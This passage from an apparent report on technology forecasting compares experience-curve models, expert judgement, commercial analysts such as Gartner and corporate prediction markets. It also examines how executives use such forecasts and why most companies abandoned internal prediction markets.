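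Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies from the test because their costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power belonged in that group, and experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear plants for decades, by roughly a factor of three. The error margins are therefore reliable only for technologies that are improving. The test also omits products that never reached the market, because they have no cost history.

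### Experts and models on the same energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, came closer to comparing experts directly with formulas. They took six energy technologies for which experts had given ranges of likely costs, produced forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws using only earlier data, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

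The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a research centre involved in the work. For 2030, experts again tended to give narrower ranges than the models. Tetlock found the same overconfidence in political experts, and it makes experts' ranges risky to plan around.

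But both methods were too pessimistic about costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, making its past a poor guide to later costs. They warn against concluding that models always forecast better. The sample was small, and the six technologies were related, so one surprise, such as a wave of subsidies, could have affected several of them.

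More recently, *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. But hydrogen made with renewable electricity has stayed more expensive than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected. *The structure of technological learning* shows that equally reasonable assumptions about electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, can lead to very different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

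The difference can come from which production experience is counted. Suppose manufacturers have built nine units of one design and one of a newer design, and then build a second of the newer one. If each design improves only through its own production, the newer design's output has doubled and its cost falls by 20%. If every lesson from either design applies to both, what matters is total output, which has risen by only a tenth, and the cost falls by 3%.

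Combining expert judgement with base rates may work better for technologies with little history, because experts seem to be better at describing a machine than at predicting its price ten years ahead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, by Sievert and colleagues, describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, but not what it will cost. The cost forecast comes from how fast costs have fallen for similar technologies. In a check on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the method's ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

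Some newer forecasts will be easy to check. *From Sputnik to Starship* uses an experience curve to forecast that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of this decade and to $300 in 2040. The forecast assumes that the total payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year, so a grader should check that assumption as well as the cost.

### Why cost curves don't pick winners

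Costs are relatively predictable because they reflect thousands of small improvements by many companies, and one company's setback rarely stops the rest. Which product will win often depends on a few decisions. A forecaster who fitted an experience curve in 2009 could have predicted that smartphones would keep getting cheaper, but not that Nokia would abandon Symbian or that app developers would prefer Android. Each such contest also happens only once, so forecasters have no series of earlier results to extrapolate from.

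Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. If a hypothetical competitor costs a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and its cost never changes, their equations give solar a 50% chance of being cheaper by 2024 and about 72% by 2030. But buyers care about more than price. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and a company may keep an expensive computer system because all its software runs on it.

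Forecasters in a tournament can at least give probabilities for such contests, but they cannot forecast an invention that the organisers have not thought to ask about. Cost models cannot cover a new invention either, because it has no cost data. These methods therefore do little to prevent errors of omission. An industry analyst who regularly talks to start-ups might do better, though Gartner's record on the smartphone is not encouraging.

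### A contest nobody seems to have run

No well-known study has scored commercial analysts and calibrated forecasters on the same questions, which would be the obvious way to compare them. Neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor Meng and colleagues included any research firm's forecasts in their scoring, and Ford's experts were the company's own staff.

Forecasters can only be ranked against others who answered the same questions, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Bryce's 35% hit rate for long-range forecasts and the Good Judgment Project's lead over its control group come from different questions, horizons and scoring rules, so comparing them cannot show that superforecasters would beat Gartner at forecasting the market for AI servers.

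The indirect evidence suggests that commercial incentives do not explain every error. In September 2022, IDC made a forecast of AI spending that turned out far too low. That same autumn, superforecasters with no product to sell also underestimated AI, giving it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025. The two errors can't be ranked, because IDC was forecasting spending rather than ability.

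The simple rules from the 2022 tournament would also be a fair minimum standard for research firms' forecasts. Gartner's forecast of phone sales in 2005 was more accurate than assuming no change, but its forecast of PC shipments in 2009 was not. A few hundred such comparisons, chosen in advance, would show whether the firm's analysts usually improve on the trend.

A direct contest would not be hard to set up. To test Gartner's forecast of AI spending in 2027, for example, an organiser could give a dozen superforecasters Gartner's definition and past figures and ask each one to predict the total Gartner will eventually report. The organiser could also extrapolate the past figures to produce a third forecast for comparison. A hundred such questions, drawn from several firms' forecasts, would begin to give meaningful results within two years.

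## How far executives rely on each kind of forecast

Even if superforecasters proved more accurate than research firms, many companies would probably keep buying from the firms, because accuracy is only part of what they pay for. It is hard to establish how much commercial forecasts influence decisions, because most of the detailed evidence comes from interviews. Analysts have a reason to make their forecasts sound influential, and executives may prefer to sound independent.

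### From the subscription to the budget

Several people can handle a forecast before it affects a budget. A company subscribes to a research firm, and its IT staff compare the latest hype cycle with the systems they already own. One analyst interviewed for *After Hype* called this a "current and future gap study", in which clients decide what to decommission, what to keep and what else to look at. The client then calls an analyst to ask whether a technology suits its appetite for risk. If it does, the hype cycle may go into a paper for the board, and the company draws up a shortlist of suppliers and sets aside money.

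Some of these steps rely on analysts but not on their forecasts. For example, the English council that dropped a software supplier after talking to Gartner was reacting to analysts' opinions of the company, not to a prediction.

The strongest claim about budgets comes from an analyst who said in a webinar that big American banks "would spend their innovation budget based on some of the" hype cycles, but named no banks and gave no amounts. "Based on" could mean that the charts determined which projects got money, or that the banks used them to illustrate lists they had already drawn up.

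The story of the clients who bought a technology too early is more convincing, because it reflects badly on the analyst who told it. The clients complained that they couldn't deploy what they had bought. The analyst said this happened earlier in their career, before learning to check more carefully whether a technology had really progressed. So some clients did treat a position on the curve as a forecast and lost money, though one analyst's recollection can't show how many.

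When Gartner dropped big data from its chart, people in that industry were reportedly "mortified", and commentators wondered whether the technology had progressed more slowly than expected. Vendors clearly cared about the chart, but it is unknown whether any buyer cut a budget because of the change.

Three heads of IT interviewed by Tech Monitor described a much weaker influence. Greg Morley of United Living gives analyst reports little weight in setting strategy and gets more from his peers and the trade press, though a prediction occasionally helps him make the case for a project. A second, unnamed head of IT had subscribed to Gartner for several years and used predictions as background, but found them "never anywhere near specific enough" to a company's starting point. Shaun Le Geyt of the charity Parkinson's UK distrusts Gartner. He said a subscription costing perhaps £10,000 or £12,000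 would have given him reports that didn't fit his plans and access to a person, which he already had through his own network.

Both sets of interviews may be accurate. Morley thinks the predictions suit "big spenders" with the scale and budget to act on them, which describes a large American bank better than a charity. Renee Murphy of Forrester told Tech Monitor that clients seek out the firm's security predictions, but she agreed that no head of IT should rely on predictions alone.

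| Type of forecast | Reported use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hype cycle | Comparing a company's systems with the market, timing purchases, setting innovation budgets | Analysts' accounts of their clients |
| Market-size forecast | Checking a company's own forecasts and business plans | Gartner's description of its product |
| Dated prediction | Background reading, and occasional support for a business case | Interviews with three heads of IT |
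| Foresight work | Preparing for several possible futures | Mostly foresight workers' own accounts |
| Internal prediction market | Judging deadlines, sales and product features | Trading data and a few anecdotes from companies |

### Reasons to buy a forecast that may be wrong

A well-known chart gives people in different jobs shared terms. Jackie Fenn said of her hype cycle that "people just saw it, and they get it". A finance director and an engineer who agree that a technology is "at the peak" can decide to wait without first agreeing on how the technology works. The chart is useful to them because they both already know it, whether or not it places the technology correctly.

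Executives can also use forecasts to protect themselves from blame. Suppose a manager's own choice of technology has a 40% chance of failing, and the one Gartner favours has a 50% chance. If the manager would lose $100,000 in future pay after the first failure but only $20,000 after the second, because they had followed standard advice, the expected losses are $40,000 and $10,000, so the manager is better off choosing the technology that is more likely to fail. Few executives would admit to this in an interview, so direct evidence is scarce. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) does observe that consultants sometimes serve more as a face-saving device than as a solution.

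Fear of missing out is easier to document. In its latest quarterly report on emerging risks, Gartner (2026) put two new AI risks in the top five, "AI strategy miscalculation" and "AI-driven competitive displacement". Companies evidently worry about choosing the wrong use of AI and about losing to competitors that choose better, though Gartner sells advice on both problems.

A company can avoid some of this worry by waiting for others to go first. In 1965 the marketing scholar Theodore Levitt called this the "used apple policy", in which a company lets a competitor take the first bite and is quick enough to get the second. Such a company needs to know what its competitors are doing now more than what will happen in five years. A chart of which technologies are attracting interest could help it even if the chart's predicted dates were inaccurate. But the policy fails if the first company to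 adopt a technology takes most of the market.

Finally, a subscription includes conversations with an analyst who talks to many other customers. Suppose the analyst's knowledge of what others paid saves a client 2% on a $5 million software contract. That $100,000 would pay for many subscriptions, even if every prediction in the library were wrong.

### What 109 companies gained from following fashion

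Executives may also benefit personally from adopting popular technology. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, tested this on 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared in *Fortune*'s rankings of America's most admired companies and had answered an annual survey about their IT budgets.

The study covered eight once-fashionable innovations, including e-commerce, data warehouses, customer relationship management and the ill-fated application service providers. Wang counted how often articles mentioned a company alongside one of these innovations while the innovation's popularity was rising. The budget survey showed how much each company planned to invest in them, so Wang could separate companies that spent money on a fashion from those that the press merely associated with it.

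| Change in the company's involvement | Reputation score the next year | CEO's salary and bonus the next year | Company performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more mentions alongside a fashionable technology | 0.52% higher | About 0.27% higher | No better or worse |
| $1 million more invested in fashionable technology | 0.66 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10 | About $45,000 higher | Worse the next year, better by the third |

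Companies gained reputation from being mentioned even when they had not invested in the technology. Chief executives whose companies did invest were typically paid more regardless of how the company performed, measured as the sum of its returns on assets, equity and sales.

The 0.66-point figure can't apply to large sums. At that rate, investing $14 million would lift a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. Measuring reputation and pay a year later makes it less likely that they caused the investment, but something else may have caused all three. For example, a confident, growing company might buy new systems, attract admiring articles and pay its chief executive more.

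The sample also biases the results in favour of following fashion, because these were large companies that could survive a bad first year and most of the eight innovations eventually became part of ordinary work. Wang contrasts these innovations with management fashions such as quality circles, which many companies dropped after gaining little from them. A company that invested in a technology that later disappeared could not expect the same gains in its third year.

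Companies gained no reputation from technologies that were past their peak in the press. An executive who wants approval therefore has to know what is fashionable now. A hype cycle can show this even if nobody can predict when the technologies will mature. But cautious clients who follow Gartner's advice and wait for the Slope of Enlightenment will adopt a technology too late to improve their reputation.

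Wang compared heavy investors with companies that invested less, not with companies that bought the same technology after the excitement had passed. Those later buyers might have had the gains without the bad first year, so the improvement by the third year may not count against waiting.

### Do forecasts make themselves true?

If enough executives act on a forecast, they could bring about the outcome it describes. Pollock and Williams say that Gartner's charts "actively shape" technological trends by influencing when companies invest, how governments set funding priorities and which start-ups seem credible. Analysts they interviewed for *After Hype* take this influence for granted. One said vendors sometimes change their plans to fit the hype cycle, for instance by speeding up work on one technology and investing less in another.

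When Gartner moves a technology up the slope of its chart, more customers may ask their suppliers about it. Suppliers might then add it to their products, and investors might fund start-ups that offer it. More choice and lower prices would make it easier for the next customers to buy. Adoption would then be higher than it would have been without the chart, which would make the analysts look perceptive.

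Pollock and Williams' main example is Juvo, the start-up that prospered after it recast its product to suit analysts. But this is a single case, known to the researchers because the company succeeded, and it concerns categories more than forecasts. Mastercard might have wanted to work with Juvo even if it hadn't recast its product.

Many forecasts have not been self-fulfilling. Well-known firms predicted enormous markets for application service providers and the metaverse, and vendors spent heavily on both, but few customers adopted either. IDC forecast that Windows Phone would overtake the iPhone, but too few people bought Windows phones for that to happen. These cases suggest that forecasts can't create demand on their own, though they may speed up the adoption of a technology customers already want or help one of two similar products win.

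A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If chip makers read that there will be a glut in 2028 and build fewer factories, the glut may not happen. The forecast would then look wrong to their customers, although it was valuable to the chip makers who acted on it.

When a technology spreads after a favourable placement, Gartner may have influenced buyers or may have noticed what they were already planning. To separate the two, a study needs placements that differ for reasons unrelated to the technologies' prospects. Suppose Gartner had 30 equally strong candidates for the last 15 places on its charts and chose among them by lottery. Three years later, an average of 12% of target companies use each technology that got a place, and 9% use each one that didn't. The three-point difference is the chart's influence. If an average of only 4% use each technology that Gartner never considered,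 comparing the charted technologies with those would show a gap of eight points, five of which would reflect the analysts' skill in choosing candidates.

Gartner's three-year limit on how long a technology may stay on the chart could serve a similar purpose to a lottery, which Gartner is unlikely to hold. If analysts apply the limit strictly, they remove technologies regardless of how well they are doing. Researchers could then check whether investment in those technologies falls compared with investment in similar ones that still have a year left.

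No study of commercial forecasts seems to have tried either approach. In an earlier article, Wang argued that the more popular a concept is in discussions of IT, the more companies adopt the innovation behind it. That would be one step between a forecast and a company's decision to adopt. But a useful product can attract both attention and customers, and forecasts are only one source of attention.

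Cowgill and Zitzewitz came closest to a proper test of whether forecasts affect outcomes, although they studied prediction markets. They hoped to choose at random which of Google's quarterly goals employees could bet on, then see whether the betting affected how the projects turned out. They gave up after calculating that, with so few goals, they could detect only an implausibly large effect. A study of the hype cycle would have far more cases.

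### Companies that tried prediction markets

Many businesses have tried calibrated methods, but few have kept using them. Siemens ran one of the first known corporate prediction markets in the 1990s, and more than a hundred companies had tried the idea within about a decade. Yagudin and colleagues list Boeing, Goldman Sachs, Intel, Microsoft, and Procter & Gamble among the companies that did. They found that most companies dropped their markets after the first trials. No full count exists of how many continued.

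| Company | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard | Around 2000 | Better forecasts of printer sales than the company's own, but use apparently stopped when its work with outside academics ended |
| Google, first market | 2005 to 2007 | 1,465 traders; ended after its main supporters left |
| Koch Industries | From March 2008 | Still running in 2013 |
| Google, second market | From 2020 | More than 10,000 employees and 175,000 predictions |

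Google started its second internal prediction market because of the uncertainty of the pandemic, and it drew about seven times as many employees as the first. Most of the questions concern company secrets, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, so outsiders can't judge how accurate the forecasts were or whether managers used them.

Yagudin and colleagues wrote their review in 2021 for Upstart, an AI lending company that was considering forecasting methods. They advised against an internal prediction market except for limited purposes. They had something to gain from that advice, because they run a forecasting consultancy, Samotsvety, which they mentioned as one of the alternatives. But they were open about how little they knew, and said they were much surer that companies abandon these markets than of why.

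### Why most of them stopped

Some markets produced forecasts that managers did not want. At Siemens, employees' bets implied that a software project would certainly miss its deadline, even when the company's planning tools showed that it could still finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they were not free to name, became a well-known failure.

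They suggest three possible motives. Managers who expect a project to disappoint may not want a clear measure of its quality before it is finished. They may already know about the problems and want to keep up everyone else's morale. Or they may fear that the forecast would count as inside information, which could oblige the company to restrict employees' share trading or disclose the problem early. Google did avoid prediction markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. The other two motives are guesses, since none of the managers publicly explained their decisions.

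The economist Robin Hanson thinks prediction markets are too politically disruptive because they take away people's excuses. In his example, the members of a hiring committee say they want the best candidate for the company but really want an ally. A market that predicted each candidate's performance would make that motive harder to hide.

Useful questions are also difficult to write, because employees have to know something about the answer, managers have to be undecided about what to do, and the wording has to be precise. Yagudin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of precise wording with the question of who will control the US Senate. A forecaster needs to know who breaks a tie and how to count independents and senators who often vote against their own party. Rules that settle these points can make the question too narrow to be useful.

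Even a good forecast may not be worth its cost. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs the company $1,000 to $40,000. Yagudin and colleagues put the cost of employees' time in Google's first market at about $1.5 million, but their range of $50,000 to $15 million is so wide that the estimate is little help in judging whether the market was good value. Forecasting next month's sales doesn't increase them, and managers may take the same steps to rescue a late project whatever its chance of finishing on time.

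A market price also comes without an explanation. If a contract that pays $1 for an on-time launch trades at 30 cents, a board can infer that the launch will probably be late, but not which supplier is causing the delay or what to do about it. An analyst can answer those questions, rightly or wrongly, and an executive can repeat the answers to colleagues. Forecasters can give reasons with their probabilities, as they can on sites like Metaculus, but few companies with internal markets seem to have asked for them.

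The four closures are the best evidence for any of these explanations, but the accounts of them are second-hand and cover only a small fraction of the companies that tried prediction markets. At Google and Hewlett-Packard, the markets seem to have ended mainly because the people who ran them left. Managers there may have had no pressing need for the forecasts, rather than disliking them.

Companies do buy statistical forecasts from start-ups that predict one thing, such as sales or which employees will leave. These start-ups have done much better commercially than prediction markets, according to Yagudin and colleagues. One of them, People.ai, raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Once such software is running, each extra prediction costs very little, and it concerns a number that some manager already has to report. Executives' reluctance to use prediction markets therefore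 doesn't prove that they reject calibrated forecasts in general.

### Decisions that scored forecasts changed

A few decisions can be traced to prediction markets, such as Google's renewed effort to hire a senior executive. In 2011 Ford announced that employees' trading had led it to decide against a Ford-branded bicycle carrier and a built-in vacuum cleaner.

Ford rejected the vacuum cleaner because of trading on its market for new features, according to its own press release. That market was badly calibrated, but its traders erred towards optimism, so if they gave the product a poor chance, the true chance was probably even lower. Ford's decision is therefore more likely to have been right than the market's calibration might suggest, though nobody can be sure, because Ford didn't make the product.

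The manager who set up the market at Koch wanted to change how his colleagues thought. He complained that people say something will happen or won't, "fail to think probabilistically", and never confront their mistakes. All but one of the employees he invited took part. He believed that the practice improved his team's forecasts and the rest of its work. That is plausible, but Koch's prices were well calibrated from the start, so they aren't evidence that anyone learned from trading, and nobody compared the team's other decisions before and after the market was introduced.

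These anecdotes are about as strong as those for the hype cycle, because both come from people who ran or sold the forecasts and say that somebody acted on them. But the prediction markets left a record of their forecasts, so a researcher could check them against the outcomes.

### AI tools and analyst subscriptions

An executive who wants an overview of a market or a list of suppliers can now ask an AI model instead of an analyst. There is little direct evidence of how many have given up a subscription for this reason, so the best available clues are in Gartner's accounts.

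Gartner's results don't show a mass departure of clients. Griffin reports that the annual value of its active subscriptions, adjusted for exchange rates, rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that its chief executive, Gene Hall, said growth had accelerated again. Gartner's shares still fell 17% as investors focused on its slow growth, according to International Business Times' *Gartner Stock Sinks 17% Despite Earnings Beat and Raised Guidance* (2026).

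Gartner lost clients between 2022 and 2025, but its revenue per client rose by more than a third. This could be because small clients decided that a chatbot was good enough while large ones kept paying to talk to analysts. It could also be because Gartner raised its prices or small clients cut their budgets for other reasons. Surveying former subscribers about what they use now could help distinguish these explanations.

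An executive who cancels an analyst subscription and asks an AI model instead may still be relying on analysts. If the model searches the web for the future of AI agents, it is likely to find Gartner's free press releases, and it may repeat a prediction about what 80% of companies will do by 2030. The executive would then be using the same forecast, but could no longer ask an analyst how Gartner arrived at the number.
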